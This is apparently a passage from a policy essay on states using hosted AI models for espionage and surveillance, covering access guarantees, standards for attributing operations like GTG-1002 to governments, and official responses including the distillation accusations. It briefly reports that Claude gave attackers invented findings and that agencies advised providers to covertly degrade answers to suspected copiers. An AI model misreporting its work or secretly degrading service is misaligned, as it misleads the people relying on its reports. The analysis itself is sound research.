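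Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the state should store the weights itself, because political interference could also disrupt the supply of open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association of start-ups and then a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly called for keeping such models available. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials in Washington. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best work. The state would keep its saved copy in either case, but the copy would become outdated, and AISI estimates that the best closed models are already several months ahead of open-weight ones on cyber tasks.

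Small states that cannot afford the computers could share them. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the European Union's joint supercomputing programme and to a supercomputer in India with Emirati funding and American chips. Sharing lowers the cost to each state but adds partners who may want a say in how the machine is used. The states would also still depend on American hardware. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index they cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

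The plan is sensible for hospitals, tax offices and power companies, but it also makes it harder for providers to restrain abusive governments. If Washington cannot switch off a model, neither can Anthropic, which is why Mali's platform survived. Woodward and Rogoyski treat states as users that need protection, and give little attention to the people those states might watch.

### What GPS and encryption suggest

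Two precedents support Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that denying access is self-defeating. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe paid for a duplicate despite being an ally, because no assurance from Washington could be fully credible.

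The other precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, companies complained, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

Each comparison fits part of the present case. Published weights spread like encryption software because copying them costs almost nothing. But an ordinary computer could run an encryption program, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of expensive processors, and the US can still control who buys those. Closed models are more like GPS because one country runs the service and others only receive it, but Europe could afford to build Galileo. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right that almost nobody can afford a leading AI model, threats to cut off access may cause a lot of wasted spending without producing a rival.

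The GPS example also weakens their first proposal. If decades of alliance did not make an American promise about satellite navigation believable, it is unclear why a promise about AI would be more believable. They partly accept this, so they recommend the fallback as well as the guarantee. They also reject the conclusion that dependent states can relax because controls eventually fail, since a control that takes a year to fail still leaves an ally a year behind.

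### Whether a guarantee could cover an intelligence service

An access guarantee is simplest to give to a water company. It is harder to give to an ally's intelligence service, which may want to use the same model to protect its own networks, analyse intercepted calls and hack another country's ministry.

Woodward and Rogoyski would give priority to national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks. They do not say whether intelligence work qualifies. A list of approved bodies would not settle that question, because some bodies do both defensive and intelligence work. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The guarantee would have to apply to specific tasks, such as testing the state's own systems, rather than whole agencies, and someone would have to check which task an agency was performing.

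The provider is best placed to check for misuse, but only if it can read the prompts. An ally's intelligence services would be very unlikely to accept that, and many governments would not want a company in San Francisco to decide whether their surveillance is lawful. The US government could judge instead, since allied services already share secrets with it. But the guarantee is supposed to protect against that government changing its mind, and it would then depend on the same government's goodwill. If the user state certified its own conduct, the promise would be easy to keep but would do almost nothing to limit misuse.

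The United Arab Emirates shows how these problems would arise. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American AI technology, so it is the sort of partner that might receive a guarantee. Anthropic has also banned a user running a covert influence campaign whom it linked to UAE officials. That ban might have broken a guarantee that protected every Emirati public body. If the guarantee had contained an exception for misuse, the UAE could have asked who decided that there was misuse, on what evidence, and why the provider's view should outweigh its own.

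A workable agreement would probably separate the two kinds of interruption. The supplier state would promise not to cut off a whole country without notice and published reasons, except in a defined emergency. The provider could still suspend a particular account at once for breaking its rules, but could not extend the suspension to unrelated ministries. A small panel of security-cleared members from both countries could review disputed suspensions afterwards. Under such an agreement, Anthropic could have stopped the Emirati operation while hospitals in Abu Dhabi kept their service.

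Even that might not have prevented the June 2026 order, because Lutnick cited an urgent security risk and would presumably have invoked the emergency exception. A requirement to give reasons would at least have let allies challenge the claim.

Intelligence services may not want such a guarantee, because any check on misuse would require them to tell outsiders what they do. They have more to gain from models they run themselves. The US government has reached a similar view. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, it directed its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems their missions depend on.

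## What evidence should tie an operation to a state

All four views on who should set the limits assume that someone can tell which state is behind an account. How much evidence they need depends on what they plan to do with it, because some mistakes are much more serious than others. A provider that bans an innocent customer loses a subscription, but a state that retaliates against the wrong government may itself break international law.

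### What a provider can see

Investigators of a hacking campaign usually start with what the attackers left on the victim's network, such as malware and the addresses of the computers that controlled it. If the attackers used an AI service, its provider also has their prompts and documents, the times they were active and the details they gave when they signed up. The provider can also learn about targets that the attackers considered but never attacked.

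Users also reveal information about themselves. Anthropic reports that one user in the Chinese operation against religious groups mentioned being an information security officer for the state. The user it linked to UAE officials gave Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users had ChatGPT polish internal work reports, which revealed their security precautions.

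But users also lie about who they are. The person who drafted the Chinese anti-torpedo specification claimed to be an American defence manufacturer. Investigators should give more weight to statements that harm the user's interests. A user gains nothing by naming a Chinese state employer to a company that bars Chinese users, but may get more help by claiming to be an American manufacturer. Months of routine internal paperwork would be even better evidence, because few people would bother to fake it.

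An AI provider cannot see the victim's network, so it may not know whether an attack command its model wrote actually worked. It also has no informants or intercepted phone calls, so it will rarely learn who gave a contractor their orders. Its records can point to the wrong person when an attacker uses a stolen API key or a reseller's account.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), by two Chinese and two European legal scholars, records where the two sides disagree. It distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic evidence to establish where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a public declaration that a state was responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution assigns the conduct to a state under the articles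 on state responsibility, and another state needs it before lawfully taking countermeasures.

The phrase "state-sponsored" could describe an intelligence officer, a contractor acting on a state's instructions, or a hacker who merely receives government money. The hacker's acts would not count as the state's own, so a company can correctly call a group state-sponsored without having shown that any state is legally responsible.

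A provider needs the least proof to ban an account, since it only has to suspect a breach of its rules. No law sets a standard of proof for publicly accusing a state. UN experts agreed in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and officials signal how certain they are with phrases such as "highly likely" or "almost certain". Chen and colleagues found that no state with a published position on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence, so a government that publishes none mainly risks not being believed. Russia comes closest to accepting such a duty, arguing that states should not publicly blame one another without supplying technical evidence.

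### Burden and standard of proof

In an international court, the state that makes an accusation normally has to prove it. The Chinese scholars would apply that principle to any dispute between two states, while the Europeans would confine it to courts and tribunals. How much proof the accuser needs varies from case to case, but scholars generally describe four standards:

- Prima facie evidence is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
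- A preponderance of evidence is more persuasive than the evidence against it.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no room for rational doubt.

In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state.

States usually act without going to court, and in those cases many scholars favour a sliding scale, on which a harsher response needs stronger proof. A government could, for example, expel a diplomat on weaker evidence than it would need to disable another state's servers. The European scholars say that international law sets no standard of proof for countermeasures, but that a state that blames the wrong government may itself commit a wrongful act. The Chinese scholars want a minimum threshold, though they are unsure whether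 anyone can define it. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard of proof.

Some writers would reverse the burden of proof, so that the state whose infrastructure an attacker used would have to prove that it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law. It would also work badly for hosted models. If a Chinese group carried out an attack using Claude in an American data centre, the United States could have to prove that it was not the attacker.

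Provider evidence has a legal advantage because a provider collects the records on its own service, which largely avoids disputes over unlawfully obtained evidence. To trace an attack itself, a victim state may have to break into computers in the country it suspects. The Chinese scholars think a state should not base a public accusation on evidence it obtained unlawfully. The Europeans would let the state use the evidence but hold it responsible for how it got it.

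The analysis of those records may be easier to challenge. Anthropic used Claude extensively to sort the data when it investigated GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Chen and colleagues say that AI tools do not change the standard of proof, but that others must be able to follow and check the results. During the same campaign, Claude reported invented findings to the attackers, so a court would have good reason to ask for the original logs as well as any summary.

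### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Anthropic often attaches a confidence level to its conclusions but does not explain in its reports what probability or kind of evidence each level represents. The levels also apply to different claims, so they are hard to compare.

| Case | Anthropic's wording | Support it made public |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | High confidence in a Chinese state-sponsored group | No reasons in the report; several in a later interview |
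| GTG-20006 | "Consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard | Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets, malware names and indicators of compromise |
| GTG-14010 | Low confidence in a contractor for Chinese state security, not a state organ | Work in Chinese, matching state priorities and draft bids to government clients |
| GTG-14022 | Medium confidence in a contractor for Chinese government clients, not a state organ | Official briefing formats, high daily volume and recommendations only a government could carry out |
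| GTG-34007 | High confidence that two units were associated with Iranian security bodies | Signs of orders from senior officials and a shared case-management system |

The full report on GTG-1002 simply calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, expressed "high confidence" in that attribution. Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the presumed goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

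The overlap in infrastructure could be the best of these reasons, but Anthropic has not published the details. The working hours suggest an office, which could as easily belong to a private contractor as to a ministry.

"Consistent with" is a weaker claim than it may sound, because the same evidence could also be consistent with another group. Three links connect GTG-20006 to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Anthropic connects its user to a campaign against hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft (2026) attributes that campaign to Storm-2945, part of the group it calls Midnight Blizzard. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* reports that Storm-2945 shares technical and operational traits with earlier Midnight Blizzard operations. Western intelligence agencies have attributed Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. If each link were independent and 90 per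 cent certain, the chain would be only about 73 per cent certain. Anthropic also cites Microsoft's work, so the two companies' conclusions may not be entirely separate.

Investigators who agree on the country behind an operation may still disagree about the agency. According to CPO Magazine, the security firm ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to a group from the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an earlier GRU operation but still named Midnight Blizzard, which is linked to the SVR. The disagreement doesn't affect Russia's legal responsibility, since the GRU and the SVR are both state organs. It does matter under the American ban on supporting military intelligence, which covers the GRU but not the SVR.

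Anthropic describes GTG-14010, the attempt to recruit informants in Syria, as aligned with the Chinese government. Its low confidence applies to the judgment that a contractor rather than a state security organ ran the operation. It does not give a separate confidence level for the Chinese state's involvement. The distinction between contractor and organ matters because a contractor's link to the state is harder to prove in law.

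In GTG-14022, the case involving briefings on Chinese dissidents, Anthropic has medium confidence that the user was a contractor and high confidence that the same user controlled two clusters of accounts, so a reader can accept the link between the accounts and still doubt the link to the government. OpenAI also separates its claims, but without numbered or named confidence levels. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says that the overlap between a campaign about technology and tariffs and an earlier Chinese operation strengthens the impression of a connection but is "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

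### The missing indicators

The November 2025 report on GTG-1002 contained no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too. He contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage, in which the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners gave detailed indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and said that existing products could detect the techniques it described. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

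Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Sharing the indicators only with these groups limits what the attackers learn about how Anthropic found them, but a small company or foreign ministry without such an agreement has to take the report on trust.

Technical indicators, such as server addresses and file signatures, would not have settled who was responsible. A bank in Jakarta might learn from a list of server addresses that GTG-1002 had attacked it, but it would learn little about the attackers' employer unless the same servers had appeared in operations that investigators had already tied to a state. The group also relied mostly on openly available tools, whose file signatures would match those of tools that many other hackers use. To support the accusation against China, Anthropic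 needed to publish its reasons, and Klein's interview shows that it could have disclosed at least some of them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report attached indicators to many of its cases. For GTG-20006, the company also named the malware, so other investigators can compare it with their own samples. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) writes that security experts largely applauded the report, though it gave no overall figures for misuse.

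The improvement is smaller in the surveillance cases. The indicators for the Chinese operation against religious groups include state priorities, types of target and typical vocabulary, which describe the user but give a defender little to search for. The entry on the two Iranian units lists no indicators, although Anthropic was highly confident about who they were.

### Skill and false trails

Investigators used to treat technical skill as a sign that a state was behind an attack. *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) describes software that helps analysts reason about who carried out an attack. One of the software's rules is that an attack required a lot of resources if it used a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. That rule looks outdated. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two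 undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws, and one of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. A single French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, a campaign that would once have suggested a well-funded team. The company now sees intent as the main difference between states and other attackers. But investigators usually have to infer intent from the choice of targets, and anyone can attack the targets a particular government would choose.

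Anthropic does not apply this conclusion consistently. The same report attributes "state-grade tradecraft" to a Chinese user researching microwave weapons, based on the breadth and sophistication of the research. Anthropic had also described GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. This was better evidence of state backing in September 2025, when few attackers seem to have had such software, than it would be now that anyone can download something similar.

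If skill no longer distinguishes states from other attackers, investigators have to rely more on clues that attackers can plant. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a January 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. The attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages they left on government websites. Security researchers rejected this claim and agreed that Russia's GRU was responsible, but several thought the attack came from its Unit 74455, known as Sandworm. In 2024, American prosecutors charged members of a different GRU unit, 29155.

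Adamov and Carlsson then gave the technical evidence to eight statistical classifiers. Five returned Sandworm, one with a score of 94 per cent. But the training data included only groups that Adamov and Carlsson class as Russian state-sponsored, so no other result was possible. ChatGPT also returned Sandworm at first, and the evidence for Unit 29155 became stronger only when the model had additional intelligence. A high score from an automated tool is therefore no substitute for evidence from outside the victim's network.

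A forger could make an operation on an AI service look like the work of the Chinese state by writing prompts in Chinese, keeping Beijing office hours and attacking Taiwanese ministries. Language is an especially weak clue now that models write convincingly in almost any dialect. A connection to servers from an earlier state operation would be harder to fake if investigators had never published the servers' addresses. Providers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some evidence, but this makes their most persuasive evidence the hardest for outsiders to check.

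There is no sign that anyone planted the evidence in GTG-1002. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model instead of a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Cases published since then make that choice less strange, because in them Chinese police and state security users used Claude for routine office work, with no apparent wish for publicity.

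### Which countries appear in the reports

The cases that American providers publish mostly involve rivals of the United States. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, five of the six weapons cases involve users in China or Russia, and eight of the ten surveillance cases involve Chinese or Iranian users. None of the cases has a US government body as the user. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that several of the ten cases probably came from China. The company presents this work as a defence of democracy, as the title of its newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* suggests.

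The influence cases are more mixed. Only three of Anthropic's nine involve Russian or Iranian state institutions. The others involve a user linked to UAE officials, companies in France and Turkey, political operators in Kenya and Bangladesh, and an exiled Iranian opposition group. Anthropic was therefore willing to expose a group that opposes the Iranian government, an adversary of the United States.

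Several things could produce the pattern without political bias. Country bans make users in China and Russia easier to catch, and approved contracts keep similar work by allies out of the reports. Western security firms have also studied Chinese and Russian hackers for years, so a provider has more known servers and methods to compare with its own records. Real differences in behaviour may also contribute, and these causes cannot be separated using the published cases.

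Suppose that 1,000 state users in China and 1,000 in allied countries misuse a service. If the provider catches 10 per cent of the Chinese users and 1 per cent of the allied ones, it will find 100 Chinese cases and 10 allied ones, even though misuse was equally common. Providers' reports are therefore good evidence that Chinese agencies misuse American models, but poor evidence that they do so more than other countries' agencies. Uneven detection is no reason to dismiss an individual finding, which should be judged on its own evidence.

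Selection can also affect individual findings. Anthropic often cites a match between an operation and a government's known priorities. Investigators know Beijing's priorities well, partly from earlier disclosures, and know much less about what an allied intelligence service might want from the same targets. A match with Chinese priorities is therefore easier to find, and it should count for little until someone has seriously considered other candidates.

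### Proposals for better standards

Independent review would let outsiders test evidence that a provider cannot publish. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that any attribution standard should exclude claims that depend on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. To protect sources, it would allow sealed submissions like those that international criminal tribunals accept, but it leaves the details to later work. Sealed submissions are hard to reconcile with the exclusion, because the accused state cannot test evidence that only the judges see. A security-cleared advocate would partly solve this problem by challenging the evidence on the state's behalf.

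Reviewing a provider's evidence should be easier than reviewing a spy agency's, because much of it is private or commercially sensitive rather than classified. Reviewers could inspect it at the company's offices. They would need to see the explanations the provider rejected as well as the one it chose. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a panel that Anthropic or the US government had picked, so some members would have to come from countries with no stake in the dispute.

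A shared format for evidence would make reports easier to compare. Investigators already use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and other frameworks to sort evidence. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) finds that these methods are slow and still depend on experts, whose judgement can be subjective or biased. Inconsistent names also make comparison harder. Adamov and Carlsson list a dozen for the hackers of Unit 29155 alone, and Anthropic's GTG numbers add another naming system. A format for AI providers would also need fields that network investigators rarely have, such as how the user got access, whether the account was shared and which personal details came only from what the user said.

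More demanding rules could also discourage disclosure. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, as warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it. A rule that providers must prove state involvement before publishing anything would discourage them further. They could instead publish the technical findings early and leave open whether a state was involved.

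### Applying one proposal to GTG-1002

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, split attribution into separate findings on the system, the operator and the command, and proving one does not establish the others. They designed this framework for autonomous cyber weapons that a state deploys. Their examples include NotPetya, destructive malware that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017. They think reused code and infrastructure prove its link to a Russian system, but they find no public record of who authorised the attack.

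To attribute a system to a state, the framework requires several independent forensic traces that together point to that state. Anthropic's records show that someone used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The overlap with earlier Chinese groups might meet the test if Anthropic let others examine it. The working hours and the holiday are weaker evidence, since any office in China would keep the same ones. The test also depends on whether the state controlled the system. This criterion fits a rented model poorly, because the attackers controlled the software that directed Claude but not the computers that ran it.

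The finding on the operator requires a record of the unit or commander that authorised the operation. No public evidence comes close to identifying either. Klein compared the targets with the goals of the Ministry of State Security, but did not say that the group belonged to it. The group apparently passed its access to other teams, which suggests a larger organisation, although a contractor with several clients might do the same. The command finding requires evidence that a commander knew or should have known what the system would do and failed to prevent its unlawful use. There is no public evidence of this either.

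On the public record, GTG-1002 was probably Chinese, but its operator and chain of command are unknown. Anthropic's unpublished evidence may justify the stronger claim, made with high confidence, that it was "state-sponsored."

The framework asks for too much when it requires a public record of authorisation. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya, yet Malik and colleagues still class the operator as undocumented because no such record has been published. The law of state responsibility does not require an authorisation record when state officers act in their official capacity. The command test comes from the law on individual commanders' criminal liability, and a victim state does not have to prove that liability either.

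For rented AI, more useful questions would be who employed the operator and, if the operator was a contractor, who gave the instructions. Anthropic could answer each question with its own confidence level, or say "unknown" where it does not know. In the Syrian case, this would have shown how sure the company was that China was involved at all.

The public evidence on GTG-1002 was enough to justify closing the accounts and warning the targets. A government that wanted to accuse China would need to add its own intelligence or see what Anthropic withheld. No state could safely base countermeasures on the published material alone. Even proof that Chinese officers ran the campaign might not justify countermeasures, because governments still disagree about whether such espionage breaks international law.

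## How governments have responded to disclosed cases

Governments have mostly left it to providers to accuse foreign agencies of misusing American AI services. No government is publicly known to have confirmed such an accusation with its own evidence, summoned an ambassador over one, or charged or sanctioned anyone for an agency's use of a hosted model. Some reactions may be missing from the public record, because governments often complain to one another in private and the international press overlooks many statements in Persian or Ukrainian.

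### The response to GTG-1002

Anthropic published its report on the Chinese espionage campaign GTG-1002 on 13 November 2025. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told reporters that he was not familiar with the details but that the accusation was groundless. He added that China opposes hacking and rejects "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*. He did not say whether any Chinese agency had used Claude.

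In the United States, the clearest official reaction came from Congress. On 26 November the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) and two subcommittee chairmen asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on 17 December about AI, quantum computing and the cloud. They treated Chinese state sponsorship as established and praised Anthropic for helping to stop the campaign. But eleven of the twelve footnotes in their letter cite Anthropic's report and the other cites a newspaper, so the letter provides no independent confirmation. No US agency or allied government is publicly known to have backed the attribution with its own evidence.

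The target states had little to react to in public. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not identify the roughly 30 targeted organisations. A government that had been warned privately could have protested only by admitting that it was a target. Other governments could not tell whether they had been targeted.

### The response to the September 2026 report

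Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 described operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Mali. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The story mentions Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets but includes no comment from Ukraine's or any other European government. Reuters published it on the same day as the report, so any of these governments may have responded later.

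The French news agency AFP reported the Iranian and Malian cases the same day, in *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (Al-Monitor, 2026). Neither government is known to have responded publicly. Most of the people under surveillance lived under the government watching them, so there was no separate target state to complain on their behalf.

Four days after the report, China's foreign ministry criticised Anthropic when asked about an essay in which its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. His answer concerned competition between the two countries and did not address Chinese police use of Claude.

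Beijing had already made its own security complaint in July, when it warned of "backdoor" risks in older versions of Claude Code. Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the product. Chinese authorities had tacitly tolerated access to American models through foreign proxies, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, but they now told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that allowed American surveillance. Anthropic's own report gives Beijing some reason to worry about what the company can see, because it describes sensitive work that local police and state security staff had typed into Claude.

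The US government's strongest measure against foreign intelligence use of AI, the order of June 2026, also affected Anthropic. MacCarthy attributes the order partly to a suspicion that users in China could use American models against American infrastructure. Both governments restricted access to an American product, which was easier than changing the other's behaviour.

### What happens in an ordinary hacking case

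On 26 August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's report, the FBI, NSA and US Cyber National Mission Force published a 36-page document on a Chinese hacking group called QTFY. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names the company behind the group, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, and two units of China's Ministry of State Security with which it had business relationships. The agencies also published indicators of compromise that anyone can download.

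The agencies listed targets by month, from the US Department of Energy in May 2018 to an American election system in June 2026, and often noted that an attempt had failed. This detail makes it possible to correct press reports. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese hackers targeted NASA, Senate, Federal Reserve, and others, Justice Department says* reports that the hackers got into the Senate, but the agencies record only an unsuccessful attempt in March 2026.

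The Justice Department used court orders to seize domains that the group's hacking platforms relied on, according to GovTech Review's *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms* (2026). In earlier cases, in March 2025, American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals over a series of attacks. The Treasury announced sanctions and the State Department offered rewards worth millions of dollars for information, as Fortune (2025) reported. Allies sometimes take part, as in August 2025, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners published a warning about Chinese state hackers.

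| Case | Who made the accusation | Known official action |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic | Congressional request for testimony |
| State-linked cases in Anthropic's report, September 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| Chinese hacking cases, March 2025 | US government | Criminal charges, sanctions and rewards |
| QTFY, August 2026 | US government | Public naming, indicators of compromise and seized domains |

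China responds in much the same words whether the accuser is a company or a prosecutor, so its response doesn't help distinguish these cases. In March 2025 Lin Jian also called the charges groundless and accused the United States of abusing sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025).

Time may partly explain the gap. The agencies publicly described QTFY eight years after its first listed attack, while GTG-1002 has been public for only about a year. American prosecutors could still charge GTG-1002's members.

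### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA publicly supported an accusation that AI providers had made. The agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

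The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Requests went through fake accounts, cloud companies and resellers, and when a provider blocked one route, operators switched automatically to another. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the data obtained by copying.

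The agencies advised providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer who fell under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such a customer could be a foreign ministry using the model through a reseller.

China rejected the accusation the following day. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). An embassy spokesman in Washington called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

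The US campaign against copying had begun months earlier. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate copying and promised to help American companies hold them accountable, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, in a cable described by TechRadar. No comparable response is known to spying by agencies through hosted models.

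### Why copying drew the stronger response

Copying threatens US companies' lead over China, which the US government badly wants to keep. According to CyberScoop, the agencies concluded from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. CNAS argues on security grounds that American progress should not help China's national security apparatus. By contrast, a Chinese security bureau that uses Claude to follow exiles in Vancouver seriously harms the exiles but does little harm to the United States.

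The evidence was also easier to use. Copying a model takes a huge number of requests, and Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Several American providers had reported the same behaviour, so the agencies could draw on more than one company's records. They did not have to show that Beijing had ordered the copying, and claimed only that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". It is much harder to prove that an agency ran an espionage campaign.

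The United States also spies, so it has reason to avoid condemning espionage in general. It has long tried to distinguish spying for governments from stealing for companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The copying accusation is one of commercial theft, although it is disputable whether a model's answers to a paying customer are trade secrets.

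A clearer international rule does not explain the difference. The Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies' complaints included a breach of the providers' terms of use. A Chinese police officer who opens a Claude account also breaks those terms, so Washington could have made the same complaint about agency users.

### The US-China talks on AI

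At the first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, the American side raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The talks then lapsed until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

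Copying seemed likely to come up again at the 2026 Washington summit, where Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda. On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set conditions for substantive discussions. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the account's demand for "a clear distinction" between real security threats and mere technological competition, and says that Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking.

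At the Washington summit in late September, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to China's summary of the meeting, as reported in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The phrase could cover a state security bureau using a false account, but it could equally refer to criminals and terrorists. No known published account of the 2026 talks mentions either state's agencies using the other country's AI services.

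The summit produced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentences in which the two governments announced them. The sentences are almost identical, and neither defines an incident. The channel would suit an accident or an attack by a group that neither government controls, but it would be a poor fit for a case like GTG-1002, because the official receiving the alert would work for the government under suspicion.

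Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would hardly restrain espionage. In the Russian campaign GTG-20006, for example, a person already made every targeting decision.

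### Ordinary espionage or a missing rule

Two possible explanations for why governments have said little each fit part of the record. They may regard spying with a commercial AI model as ordinary espionage, which they practise themselves and expect from others. Or they may object to it but have no agreed rule to invoke.

If governments accept state use of foreign AI services as ordinary espionage, it makes sense that the United States opposed new binding obligations at the UN in July, because a country with large intelligence services gains from leaving espionage unregulated. But the United States also responds to ordinary espionage by charging Chinese hackers, seizing their domains and sanctioning the people they work with. If AI made no difference, some cases involving AI should eventually bring the same response. The government does not act publicly against every hacking group, so the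 absence of charges in one or two recent cases proves little.

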